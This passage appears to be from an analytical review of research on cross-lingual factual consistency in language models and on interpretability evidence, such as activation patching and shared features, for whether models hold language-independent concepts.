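If a model is right on 80% of questions in one language and 60% in another, an overlap above 48% (80% of 60%) is not necessarily a sign that both languages draw on the same knowledge, because some questions are easier than others in every language. Suppose half the questions are easy, with accuracies of 100% and 90%, and half are hard, with accuracies of 60% and 30%. The averages are still 80% and 60%. Even if results in the two languages are independent within each half, the model will be right in both on 54% of the questions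 (half of 90% plus half of 18%). Two strangers who each spoke one of the languages could produce the same overlap, because both would know easy facts such as the capital of France.

Raw figures are even harder to interpret when more than two languages are compared. In *PolyFact*, von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) turned 58,807 facts from Wikidata into four-option questions, each in 12 languages. They tested OLMo-2 7B, which was trained mostly on English, and the more multilingual Qwen-2.5 7B. OLMo averaged 46.7% in nine widely used languages and 37.5% in Indonesian, Bengali and Swahili, but got only 1.7% of the facts right in all 12. Qwen averaged 54.2% and 42.3% in the same two groups, and got 5.3% of the facts right in all 12.

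These totals are very low, but they count only facts that a model got right in all 12 languages. If success in each language were independent, OLMo would have got fewer than one fact in 10,000 right in all of them, and Qwen about three. The models' knowledge in different languages is clearly connected, though some of the overlap must come from facts that are easy in every language.

von Rad and colleagues also used RankC, a measure that Jirui Qi and colleagues introduced in 2023. It compares how a model ranks all N options in two languages, L₁ and L₂:

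RankC = Σⱼ wⱼ × |Topⱼ(L₁) ∩ Topⱼ(L₂)| / j, where wⱼ = e⁻ʲ / Σₖ e⁻ᵏ.

Topⱼ is the set of the j options the model ranks highest, and both sums run from 1 to N. The score for a test is the average over all its questions. With four options, agreement on the top option has a weight of 0.64. The rankings A, B, C, D and A, C, B, D score 0.88, while A, B, C, D and B, A, C, D score 0.36. Since two random rankings of four options score 0.38 on average, OLMo's 0.57 and Qwen's 0.62 are less impressive than they seem.

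Training can change accuracy and consistency separately. Ordinary fine-tuning on PolyFact raised OLMo's accuracy by about four points, but its consistency score, RankC, fell slightly, and the share of facts it got right in all 12 languages hardly changed. Training a model to assign similar probabilities to the options in different languages raised RankC by 0.06 but accuracy by only one or two points.

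von Rad and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency comes less from missing knowledge than from unreliable access to it. Their best evidence comes from a third method, which gave the model a reward for each correct answer and a bonus for getting a fact right in every language. It raised OLMo's accuracy on another test, without answer options, from 13.3% to 19.2% in ten languages that the training had not covered. The training could hardly have taught OLMo many new facts in those languages, although some of the gain may have come from learning to give short answers in the expected form.

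Guessing is another source of inconsistency. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, Mosolova and Seddah (2026) tested 30 models with 7 to 70 billion weights, from families including Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3.5, Aya, Apertus and EuroLLM. The models answered 3,300 four-option quiz questions in English, French, Italian, German, Spanish and Dutch. For 52% of the questions, on average, a model was right in some languages and wrong in others. Mosolova and Seddah take this as a sign that access to facts depends on the language.

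That figure alone doesn't support their conclusion. Imagine a model that knows 30% of the answers in every language and guesses at random whenever it doesn't know. Its accuracy would be 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.25 = 47.5%, almost exactly the average in this study. It would get mixed results on

0.70 × (1 − 0.75⁶ − 0.25⁶) ≈ 58%

of the questions, even though everything it knew was available in all six languages. Real models don't guess at random, and they may lean towards the same wrong option in several languages, which would explain why the actual figure is lower.

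Differences in average accuracy are better evidence, because guessing affects every language equally. LLaMmlein 7B, which was trained only on German text, scored 46% in German, 43% in English and 36% to 39% in the other four languages. But it had barely learned those languages, so its results are weak evidence about models that understand both versions of a question.

### Recovering facts by changing language

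Diskind and colleagues, who found that models recovered facts by changing language, used two sets of questions. ECLeKTic measures whether knowledge transfers between languages, because it covers subjects that have a Wikipedia article in only one of 12 languages and scores only questions in the other 11. CLIKE measures ordinary recall, using more general facts from Wikidata that Wikipedia also covers in the language of the question. It spans 13 languages, and the researchers used about 18,000 of its questions on 2,000 subjects.

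The two sets together cover 17 languages: English, French, Italian, Spanish, Portuguese, German, Indonesian, Russian, Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Hindi, Bengali, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Hebrew and Arabic. The six models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen 3 235B and Grok 4.1 Fast. They had no access to outside information, and the instructions were always in the language of the question.

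| What the model did | CLIKE | ECLeKTic |
|---|---|---|
| Answered directly | 54.6% | 38.4% |
| Reasoned in the question's language | 62.1% | 44.6% |
| Reasoned in English | 66.2% | 47.6% |
| Reasoned in the language of the Wikipedia article, which the prompt named | not tested | 51.0% |
| Considered where the fact came from, then chose a language | 70.4% | 53.1% |

The models therefore improved more than twice as much when they chose a language after considering the fact's origin as when they reasoned in the question's language. The margins of error appear to be for one model rather than all six pooled, but all six improved on ECLeKTic when they used other languages.

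The gains on CLIKE were largest in the languages where direct answers had been least accurate. Accuracy rose from 39.3% to 66.8% in Japanese and from 43.3% to 67.0% in Arabic, but only from 66.5% to 75.5% in English. CLIKE's facts are also available in the language of the question, so the models' difficulty wasn't limited to facts documented only in other languages.

In one example, a model had to answer a question in Italian about where Rubén Saúl Stiglitz took his law degree. When it reasoned in English, it answered the University of Buenos Aires, a natural guess for an Argentine lawyer. When it could choose the language, it identified the name as Hispanic, translated the question into Spanish and correctly answered the National University of La Plata.

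Names in another script cause further trouble. In one example, a model had to answer a Japanese question about which company built the Preconsa district. When it translated the question into English, it misread the name as "Prikon" and found nothing. When it used Spanish instead, it recovered the right spelling and gave PRECONSA as the company. The first attempt failed because the model did not recognise the name, much as Pierre failed to recognise London.

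The results of Diskind and colleagues support the view that both the change of language and the extra reasoning help models recall facts, although the researchers mainly credit the change of language. On ECLeKTic, reasoning in English scored only three points higher than reasoning in the question's language. The models also did slightly better when they worked out a fact's origin than when the prompt named the right language. Working out that Stiglitz is Argentine may itself help a model remember where he studied.

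Repeated attempts in the question's language also help. When a model made 13 such attempts and then picked the best answer, it scored 50.6% on ECLeKTic, not far below the 53.1% for one attempt with a choice of language. The single attempt took far less computation, and 13 attempts with a choice of language scored 59.3%. Changing languages is therefore an efficient way to find a fact, but the model can also find some of the same facts through repeated attempts in the original language.

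Recovered knowledge is good evidence that the original failures didn't come from misunderstanding the question. The model itself had to get from the Italian question to the Spanish one, which it couldn't have done reliably if the Italian words had meant nothing to it. A wrong answer in Italian therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the concept of a university or a degree.

The recovery doesn't show that the model has those concepts either. A system might convert Italian phrases into Spanish ones using memorised pairs, then produce "La Plata" because that name often appears near "Stiglitz" in Spanish text. To rule this out, testers would need questions that look similar but have different answers, such as where Stiglitz taught, or questions that require the model to use the recovered fact, such as which city he probably lived in as a student.

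### Consistency beyond accuracy

A model that becomes more accurate usually also becomes more consistent, since two correct answers to the same question normally match. Diskind and colleagues devised a stratified test to find out whether using other languages improves consistency by more than this. They sort each pair of answers into one of three groups: both right, one right, or both wrong. They measure how often the answers match in each group under the old method, and then calculate how consistent the new method would be if only the sizes of the groups had changed:

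expected consistency = Σₛ P_old(match | s) × P_new(s),

where s stands for the group. The numbers in this example are invented:

| | Both right | One right | Both wrong | Overall consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs, old method | 40% | 30% | 30% | |
| Matching answers, old method | 100% | 0% | 20% | 46% |
| Share of pairs, new method | 60% | 20% | 20% | |
| Expected matches, new method | 100% | 0% | 20% | 64% |

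If the new method's actual consistency were 70%, greater accuracy would explain 18 points of the improvement and leave six unexplained.

The real results were similar. Direct answers matched across languages 49.8% of the time. When the models reasoned in each of a fixed set of languages and combined the results, consistency rose to 74.1%, compared with an expected 68.1%. When they chose one language freely, without first considering the fact's origin, consistency was 70.8%, compared with an expected 66.4%. Reasoning in the question's language gave 58.5%, compared with an expected 56.8%. All three differences from the expected values were too large to be due to chance.

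The extra consistency must come mainly from wrong answers. Two right answers nearly always match, and a right answer hardly ever matches a wrong one, so the match rate can change much only when both answers are wrong. In the invented example, pairs of wrong answers would have to match half the time instead of a fifth of the time. The models had apparently become more likely to make the same mistake in both languages.

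Making the same mistake in several languages can be a sign of a shared conception. Someone who wrongly believes that arthritis occurs in muscles should express that belief in every language they speak. But a model that works through the same set of languages whatever language the question is in will tend to repeat its mistakes across languages, even if it stores its knowledge separately for each one. The questions it still gets wrong under the new method may also have an especially tempting wrong answer. The test controls for accuracy, but not for either of these possibilities.

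Testers also need to ask each version in a separate conversation, because a model that has already written down one answer can simply translate it. When models answered in several languages within a single response, all the answers matched in 99% of cases.

### Language-dependent recall in models and people

Some questions have more than one right answer. The chess champion Boris Spassky was a citizen of both the Soviet Union and France, so a model can correctly name one country in one language and the other in another. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (Manev, 2026) included such cases in a test of Gemma 3 12B, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen 3 30B-A3B and Llama 4 Maverick. Each model answered every question ten times at each of two levels of randomness, in English, German, Spanish, Bulgarian, Swedish and Korean.

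Manev compared the resulting sets of answers using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 if each answer is equally common in two languages and 1 if the languages have no answers in common. The average distance was 0.13 for capital cities, 0.36 for religions and 0.41 for occupations. A question about a capital usually has only one correct answer, but a person may be both an actor and a producer.

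Some of this distance is due to chance. Suppose a model is equally likely to call someone an actor or a producer, whatever the language. It could easily answer "actor" six times out of ten in German and four times out of ten in Spanish, which would give a distance of 0.17. Manev argues that the differences are systematic, on the grounds that they were similar at both levels of randomness, but chance could also produce differences of similar size at both. A same-language baseline, like the same-wording one in *JudgeSense*, would show how much of the distance to subtract.

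Other evidence suggests that the answers a model tends to give in one language are often available in another. Manev asked Gemma 3 12B questions in English but told it to adopt the perspective of a typical person from Bulgaria, Germany or Spain. In eight of nine comparisons, its answers moved closer to those it gave in that country's language. So the language of a question seems to affect which of several available answers the model gives, and not only whether it can give one.

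Bilingual people's answers also depend on the language of the question. In a 2007 study, Viorica Marian and Margarita Kaushanskaya asked speakers of Mandarin and English to name a statue of someone standing with a raised arm and looking into the distance. They were more likely to name the Statue of Liberty when asked in English, and a statue of Mao Zedong when asked in Mandarin. Marian and Ulric Neisser reported a similar effect on personal memories in 2000. Russian immigrants to the United States recalled more events from their Russian-speaking lives when interviewed in Russian, and more from their English-speaking lives when interviewed in English.

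Language can also affect how well people recall what they have recently learned. Elizabeth Spelke and Sanna Tsivkin (2001) taught Russian–English bilingual students some facts in Russian and others in English, then tested them in both languages. The students recalled exact numbers better in the language they had learned them in. For approximate numbers and facts without numbers, the language made no difference.

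None of these people lacked the concept of a statue, a memory or a number. The Nigerian survey question also asked for exact numbers, and a student who had learned in English that the women were aged 15 to 49 might well have some difficulty recalling this in another language. But the students' difficulty was a matter of degree, whereas Llama 3.1 8B, when tested in Korean, accepted most of the false statements that Park and colleagues made by replacing the subject with a related one. Slow or unreliable recall is compatible with having a concept, but regularly accepting false statements is harder to reconcile with having one, unless the model doesn't know the language well enough to understand them.

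## Whether different wordings share one internal state that guides the answer

A language model might correctly give the opposite of "hot" in English, give the opposite of "chaud" in French, and answer a multiple-choice version of the same question. It may be using one representation of opposites for all three tasks, or it may have learned three separate routines that happen to agree. Contrast pairs and new questions can make separate routines less plausible, but Block's machine shows that no set of answers rules them out, so researchers also examine what happens inside the network.

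To establish that one representation guides all three answers, they need evidence for three claims:

- The activations contain the information that the question is about opposites.
- This information takes the same form in English, in French and in the multiple-choice version.
- The model uses the information to choose its answer.

If a probe can pick out questions about opposites, that is evidence that the network's activations encode this information. It doesn't establish that different wordings share one internal state, because the probe might need retraining for every format. If a probe trained on English questions also works on French ones, that is evidence of a shared state, but the state might still not affect the answer. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the activations and check whether the answer changes as predicted.

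### A common cause for related answers

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, offers a philosophical standard for such evidence. She argues that language models can have tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it in 1990, which lies between explicit knowledge of a rule and mere conformity to it. A system has explicit knowledge of a rule if it looks the rule up, as a program might in a database. It merely conforms to a rule if its answers fit the rule, but the same answers usually fit many other rules too. A network with tacit knowledge contains no written rule, but the causes of its answers are organised as the rule describes.

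Budding imagines a small network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". It might have memorised each sentence separately, so that ten sentences about the Eiffel Tower lead to "Paris" by ten independent routes. Or all ten might pass through one mechanism, a "causal common factor", while sentences about the Brandenburg Gate pass through another. Only the second network has tacit knowledge of where the Eiffel Tower is. The two networks can behave identically, but intervening on their internals would distinguish them. Altering the common factor would change all ten answers about the Eiffel Tower and none about the Brandenburg Gate, whereas altering one memorised route would change only one answer.

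Davies also required that inputs with the same meaning share a property that sends them to the common mechanism. He thought neural networks would fail this condition, because their activations for "coffee" differ between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that the activations need only be close together, and that a language model's embedding layer, which turns each token into its first vector, already puts similar words near each other. This answers Davies only in part, because the embedding layer handles tokens one at a time. It can place "big" near "large", but later layers have to bring together paraphrases with different structures.

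Her main evidence comes from an experiment that Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022. They edited the weights of GPT-J, an early open language model, so that it would place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. GPT-J then usually gave the new location when the question was paraphrased, and its answers about most unrelated facts stayed the same. This is roughly what a causal common factor would produce. But Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that edits in other parts of the network worked about as well. A successful edit therefore shows that the new information affects the answers to many wordings, but it doesn't show that the original answers all depended on the part of the network that was edited.

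A perfect result would rule out the explanation that GPT-J had memorised ten unrelated sentences, but it would not prove that the model had a concept of the Eiffel Tower. Budding notes that tacit knowledge may serve only one purpose, as a speaker's knowledge of grammar serves to form sentences, while beliefs are available for many. Evans required free recombination, and a common cause for ten sentences about location falls short of that.

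### Moving a concept from one translation to another

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) tested whether different languages share an internal state that guides the answer. They used activation patching, which involves running a network on two inputs, copying activations from the first run into the second, and observing the effect on the output. Their main model was Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31.

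Each prompt contained five translated words as examples and a sixth word for the model to translate. In a typical pair, the first prompt asked for the Italian translation of the German word for "book", and the second asked for the Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon". For each of 200 pairs, Dumas and colleagues copied the activations at the end of the first prompt into the same place in the second, one layer at a time.

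| Layer at which they copied the activations | Most likely answer |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12 to 16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17 to 31 | "Book" in Italian |

After the copying, the remaining layers can still draw on the second prompt, so they fill in whatever the copied activations don't yet specify. At layer 11 the activations specify neither the language nor the word. A few layers later they specify Italian, but the model still takes "lemon" from the second prompt. By layer 17 they specify both. So the model determines the output language before the concept. Constanza Fierro and colleagues, however, found the opposite order when multilingual models recalled facts.

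Two explanations fit these results. The model might represent the concept separately from the language, or it might have a separate representation of "book" for each language and a routine for converting each into the others. If the representations are separate and simply add up, the activations for concept C in language ℓ are

z(C, ℓ) = z(C) + z(ℓ),

and their average over k languages is

z(C) + [z(ℓ₁) + … + z(ℓₖ)] / k.

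If languages shared one representation of "book", averaging would preserve the concept and blur only the language. But if each language had its own unrelated representation, the average would be a mixture that no conversion routine could handle.

To test whether different wordings share an internal state, Dumas and colleagues copied activations from one translation prompt into another, at the word to be translated, in a chosen layer and every later one. With activations from a single German prompt about a book, Llama 2 produced the Chinese word for "book" as long as the copying began no later than layer 15. They then averaged activations from five prompts about the same concept, with input words in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. This made the correct Chinese word more probable than a single prompt had. Averaging prompts that all used the same pair of languages did not, so the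 mixture of languages seems to have helped. Averaging across languages also improved results in Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B.

Some of the gain in this translation test may have come from the Chinese word for the concept, since one of the five averaged prompts contained it and the correct answer was also in Chinese. Dumas and colleagues avoided this problem in another experiment, in which they averaged activations from non-English prompts and inserted them into a prompt that asked Llama 2 for a definition in English. The resulting definitions were about as close to those in a multilingual dictionary as those Llama 2 wrote when it saw the English word, or closer. Activations from translation prompts worked about as well as activations from definition prompts, so the same internal state could serve two different tasks.

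This is good evidence for all three claims, at least for the concepts tested. But those were mostly things that are easy to draw and that most languages have a simple word for. Dumas and colleagues did not test words such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods. The Dutch verbs for cutting with a knife and cutting with scissors would be an even harder test. Representations of a concept such as "book" could also differ between languages, since the averaging result requires only that they share a component large enough for the model to use.

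### Features shared between languages

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has looked for shared components in a larger model. Its researchers train a second network to rebuild the model's activations from a few components at a time. These components, called features, are directions in the space of possible activations. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as a city or a type of programming error.

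In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Many of the same features were active in all three languages, including some for smallness and some for opposites, while other features depended on the language. When the researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, the model gave a word meaning "small" in the language of the prompt. When they replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", it gave a word for "cold". They could also change the language separately, and the same replacements worked in all three languages.

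Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, tested whether shared features depend on training mostly on English. They trained small GPT-2-style models, with 12 layers and about 178 million weights, on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up 20% to 90% of the training text. They found features using cross-layer transcoders, auxiliary networks in which each feature can contribute to the output of several later layers. This makes it easier to trace how one feature leads to another.

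They scored each feature by how evenly its activity was spread over the five languages. If p(ℓ) is the share of the feature's active text sequences that are in language ℓ, the score is

H = −Σ p(ℓ) log p(ℓ) / log 5.

A feature scores 0 if it is active in only one language, 0.43 if it is equally active in two, and 1 if it is equally active in all five. In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the first layers, high in the middle and lower again near the end. This pattern appeared with every mixture of languages, and also in a model trained only on French, German, Arabic and Chinese, so shared features can develop without English. Llama 3.2 1B had the same pattern, but a four-layer model did not.

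A feature that responded to the start of every sentence, or to every full stop, would score as perfectly multilingual without being a concept. Harrasse and colleagues therefore also traced the features behind particular answers, such as the completion of "Winter, spring, summer, and autumn are the four". Middle layers again contained clusters of features used for several languages. When the researchers switched off the late-layer features for one language and added those for another, words in the second language became much more likely. Getting exactly the right word usually required further adjustments.

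### Units tied to a script

Other findings seem to support the opposite conclusion. Hindi speakers often type their language in Latin letters, writing "pani" for पानी (water). The words are the same, so a model with a language-independent representation of water should be able to use it for both. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) compared the units that respond to each kind of text in two Gemma 2 models (2B and 9B) and two Llama models (Llama 3 8B and the smaller Llama 3.2 1B). The units included single neurons and features.

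They first selected units that were active mainly in one language, separately for sentences in the original script and for the same sentences in Latin letters. They then measured the overlap between the two sets with the Jaccard formula, this time applied to units instead of words. In Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap was typically below 0.3 for languages that don't normally use the Latin alphabet. The units for Hindi in Latin letters also had close to zero overlap with those for English, so the model wasn't treating romanised Hindi as English. Even removing the accents from romanised Hindi produced a largely different set of units.

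Shuffling the words of a sentence had much less effect. For Chinese, Japanese, Thai, Korean and languages written in Cyrillic, the overlap between units for normal and shuffled text often exceeded 0.7. These units evidently respond more to characters than to grammar. The larger models could translate romanised text reasonably well, so its separate units don't simply reflect a failure to understand it.

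Verma and colleagues conclude from their experiment that models process different scripts through "disjoint latent spaces". Taken literally, this would contradict Dumas and colleagues, but the experiment doesn't support so strong a conclusion. It kept units with a strong preference for one language and discarded those that were equally active in many. The units it kept would score close to 0 on the measure used by Harrasse and colleagues, whereas a shared representation of water would have to lie mainly in units that score close to 1. Language-specific units could differ between scripts even if other units don't. Verma and colleagues accept this elsewhere, describing language-neutral components that coexist with script-specific neurons.

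Their interventions also suggest that the script-bound units help determine the form of the output. In Llama 3.2 1B, they replaced the activations of units specific to Hindi script with average values from English text. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, fell to 31% of its normal level, but only because the model had switched to fluent English. The same replacement in units that responded to both versions of Hindi raised perplexity by just 5%. The units specific to Hindi script therefore act somewhat like the late language features that Harrasse and colleagues found.

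The two sets of results would conflict if a word's meaning were also stored separately for each script. Researchers could settle this by patching the activations for "pani" into a prompt in Hindi script, as Dumas and colleagues did with German and Chinese, and checking whether the model translates the word as "water".

### How much of a representation is shared

Mathewson (2026), in *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation*, estimated how the shared and language-specific parts compare in size in a translation model. He used the smallest version of Meta's NLLB-200, which has 600 million weights and translates among 200 languages. He gave it words for 101 basic concepts, such as water, night and dog, in 135 languages, and recorded the activations. He then divided the variation in the activations into a part due to the concept, a part due to the language, and a remainder that depended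 on the particular combination of concept and language.

When the words appeared alone, the concept accounted for 44.7% of the variation, the language for 25.7% and the combination of the two for 29.6%. When Mathewson put each word into the English sentence "I saw a … near the river", the figures were 64.4%, 3.8% and 31.8%. The sentence apparently reduced the differences between languages, but it was always in English, so the figures for single words are probably a better guide to what each language contributes.

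Mathewson also divided the average distance between different concepts by the average distance between versions of one concept in different languages. For words on their own, the ratio was only 1.15, barely above the 1.01 he got by shuffling the concept labels. After he subtracted each language's average activation from all its words, the ratio rose to 2.46, and it reached 2.60 when he compared only languages written in different scripts. Much of the separation between languages was therefore a constant shift that applied to every word in a language, which is the additive structure that Dumas and colleagues had proposed. A researcher who looked only at the raw activations could easily mistake this shift for a separate space for each language.

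The remaining 30% or so is substantial. Some of it may reflect real differences in meaning, since pronouns matched less well across languages than words for people, and some languages have several words for "we". Some may also be noise or bad translations. NLLB-200 is also a favourable case, because its developers trained it to translate, and a shared representation makes it much easier to translate between 200 languages. Mathewson measured the arrangement of the activations without changing them, so his results support the claim that languages share a representation but don't test whether the model uses it.

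### Opposites in three formats

Evidence of sameness and evidence of use can come apart, even within one model. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) searched the same models separately for the parts that represent a relation most consistently and the parts that do most to produce the answer. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 2.5 72B on seven relations:

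- from a word to its opposite ("hot" to "cold");
- from a word to its category ("apple" to "fruit");
- from a cause to its effect ("rain" to "wet");
- from a word to a synonym ("big" to "large");
- from a word to its translation ("house" to "maison");
- from the present tense to the past ("run" to "ran");
- from the singular to the plural ("cat" to "cats").

Each prompt gave several solved examples of a relation without naming it, and the model had to continue the pattern. Each of the seven relations appeared in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. There were 50 prompts for each relation in each format, or 1,050 in total.

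Opiełka and colleagues then ranked the models' attention heads in two ways. The first ranking used activation patching. They broke the pattern in a prompt by changing the example words, so that "house" led to "cold" and "eagle" led to "small", and then asked for the word that should follow "clean". Into this prompt they copied one head's average activation from intact prompts about opposites. The head's effect was

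P(correct answer | broken prompt, copied activation) − P(correct answer | broken prompt).

A head has a large effect if its activation alone makes "dirty" much more likely. Adding up the activations of the heads with the largest effects gives what earlier research by Eric Todd and colleagues called a function vector.

The second ranking was based on the heads' activations alone, without the model's answers. For each head, the researchers calculated how similar its activations were for every pair of prompts, then compared the results with an ideal pattern in which only prompts about the same relation are similar. A head would score well if its activations were similar for an English question and a multiple-choice question about opposites, but not for two multiple-choice questions, one about opposites and the other about plurals. Opiełka and colleagues call the sum of the top-scoring heads'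 activations a concept vector.

Function vectors depended heavily on the format of the prompt. In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors from prompts of the same type had an average similarity of 0.90, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles. For the same relation, the similarity between vectors from open and multiple-choice questions was near 0. The multiple-choice prompts still formed a separate group when the model had to answer with a word instead of a letter, so the letter answers don't fully explain the difference. Concept vectors grouped mainly by relation, although they retained some information about the format.

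The two rankings also had different heads at the top. The table shows how many heads ranked near the top of both, and how many would be expected to do so if the rankings were unrelated.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In both top 5s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| In both top 20s | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| In both top 100s | 28 | 6 | 39 | 13 |
| Expected in both top 100s by chance | 10 | 2 | 13 | 2 |

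The few attention heads with the greatest effect are almost never the ones that represent the relation most consistently. The rankings by effect and by consistency overlap more when each is extended to its top 100 heads. In three of the models, the two top 100s share about three times as many heads as chance would predict, and in Qwen 2.5 72B they share more than six times as many.

### The "salty" example

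Opiełka and colleagues next added the vectors to the models' activations to see what they would do. Their prompts mixed two patterns, some examples giving the opposite of an English word and others giving its French translation. The last word was "salty". Without interference, Llama 3.1 70B gave a probability of 49% to "sa", the beginning of the French "salé", and only 2% to "sweet". The researchers then added a vector for opposites taken from one of the three formats. These were the largest resulting increases in probability, in percentage points:

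| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| Open questions in French | "su", +31, and "dou", +27 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple-choice questions | an opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The French function vector pushed the model towards the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", two French words for "sweet", so it carried the language as well as the relation. The multiple-choice function vector pushed the model towards the opening bracket of answers such as "(d)", which is useless here. The concept vector pushed it towards "sweet" whatever the vector's source. In a Spanish version of the experiment, concept vectors taken from English prompts pushed the model towards Spanish opposites, so they weren't simply vectors for English opposites.

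Concept vectors usually had a weaker effect than function vectors whose format matched the prompt, and almost no effect when the prompt contained no examples of the relation. A function vector for opposites can make the model produce opposites without examples, whereas a concept vector seems only to strengthen a pattern the model has already detected.

### From invariance to use

In these four models, the heads that patching identifies as driving the answers are not the most invariant ones, and their activations vary greatly with the format. Even if an internal state that stays the same across languages and formats is an abstract representation of the relation, researchers therefore can't conclude from its invariance that it explains the model's correct answers.

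The patching results don't show that the model ignores the invariant heads either, because they tested only whether a single head could restore the answer to a broken prompt. A head that works only in combination with others, or only when the examples make sense, would fail that test even if the model normally relied on it. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the concept heads may detect the relation while the function heads carry out the task, or that the concept heads may be a backup that ordinarily makes little difference. Switching off the concept heads in intact prompts would help to decide between these explanations. If the model then performed worse in all three formats, it would depend on those heads. If its performance didn't change, the concept heads might be a backup, or other heads might have taken over their role.

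Steering experiments don't settle this, because they use unnaturally strong signals. The researchers multiplied the vectors by 10 or 15 before adding them. The "salty" example therefore shows that later layers can respond to a concept vector, but not that they do so during normal processing.

Function vectors don't clearly fail Davies's condition either, since it requires a common mechanism rather than a common state. Opiełka and colleagues copied activations from prompts in one format into broken prompts in another, and kept finding some of the same function heads in Llama 3.1 70B. Activations from multiple-choice questions raised the probability of the correct answer to open English questions by up to 23 percentage points, although transfers in the other direction had very little effect. So two vectors can be nearly at right angles and still share something the model can use. But the same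 few heads also work on plurals and past tenses. To satisfy Davies's condition, something in them would have to be used for opposites in every format but not for the other relations.

Dumas and colleagues found an internal state that was both shared across wordings and used to produce the answer. Their result may differ from that of Opiełka and colleagues because the tasks differ. Dumas and colleagues copied activations at the word for a familiar object, where the model has to process the word's meaning. Opiełka and colleagues studied the end of the prompt, where the model has to apply a relation and prepare an answer in the required format. A model could represent salt and sugar the same way across formats but use a separate procedure for giving opposites in each one.

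An invariant representation can also accompany a wrong answer. In *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025) compared the concept vectors behind Llama 3.1's 168 correct and 132 incorrect answers to open questions. The vectors often identified the right relation even when the answer was wrong. As with the Arabic claims that Ahmad and colleagues studied, the activations contained relevant information that the answers didn't reveal. But the model may have recognised that a question asked for an opposite without knowing the opposite of that particular word, so these failures may not all be cases of hidden knowledge.

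Not every relation had an invariant vector. The same experiments tested "previous" and "next" with familiar lists, such as the days of the week, and with rows of letters or words in which the model had to find the item beside a marker. No set of heads represented "next" in the same way for Tuesday following Monday and for a letter following an asterisk. However, the first task requires the model to remember a list, while the second requires it to read positions from the prompt. Because of this difference, the lack of a shared vector is weaker evidence against a concept of "next" than a difference between English and French would be.

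### Features as concepts, and parallel mechanisms

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that some internal features amount to conceptual understanding. They start from Wittgenstein's remark that one kind of understanding consists in "seeing connections". On their account, a model has conceptual understanding of something when it has a feature that connects the many ways that thing can appear. They distinguish this from understanding facts, which link one feature to another, and from understanding principles, which unify many facts.

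In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. It was active when a text named the bridge or described it without naming it, in several languages, and when the model was given a picture of it. Its strongest activity occurred only for this bridge, so it was not a general feature for bridges or landmarks. When the researchers amplified it, the model kept bringing conversations back to the bridge, and even gave the bridge as its answer when asked which food at McDonald's had the most calories.

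The feature provides some evidence for all three claims, since it contains information about the bridge, does so across words and pictures, and affects what the model writes. The evidence of use is again the least direct, because mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge in reply to a question about hamburgers is not good use of the concept. A better test would be to weaken the feature during ordinary questions about the bridge and check whether answers about its colour, location and length all get worse while answers about the Brooklyn Bridge don't. Beckmann and Queloz also acknowledge that the networks researchers use to find features sometimes split one feature into several or pick up statistical artefacts.

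Their standard is also lower than Evans's. A feature could connect every description of the Golden Gate Bridge even if the model couldn't combine it freely with other features. Beckmann and Queloz think directions in activation space make such combinations easy, because a model can add the direction for "tall" to the direction for a mountain. But if a text mentions a tall mountain and a low bridge, adding directions doesn't record which property belongs to which object. The model must also keep track of that, and it relies heavily on attention to do so.

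Beckmann and Queloz argue that even where models have understanding of this kind, it differs radically from human understanding because of what they call parallel mechanisms. A model can have several mechanisms that handle the same task side by side. Asking whether a correct answer comes from a concept or from surface features is therefore misleading, since both may contribute.

A 2023 experiment by Neel Nanda and colleagues shows how two mechanisms can coexist in one network. They trained a single-layer network to add numbers modulo 113, which means subtracting 113 from any total of 113 or more, so that 55 + 71 = 13. The network soon memorised its training examples but failed on new sums. Later it developed a general method, which treats each number as an angle and adds the angles. The researchers tracked the two mechanisms separately by switching off the parts responsible for the general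 method in one test and everything else in another. The general method was in place before the network did well on new sums, and the network's accuracy on those sums became nearly perfect only as training removed the memorised answers.

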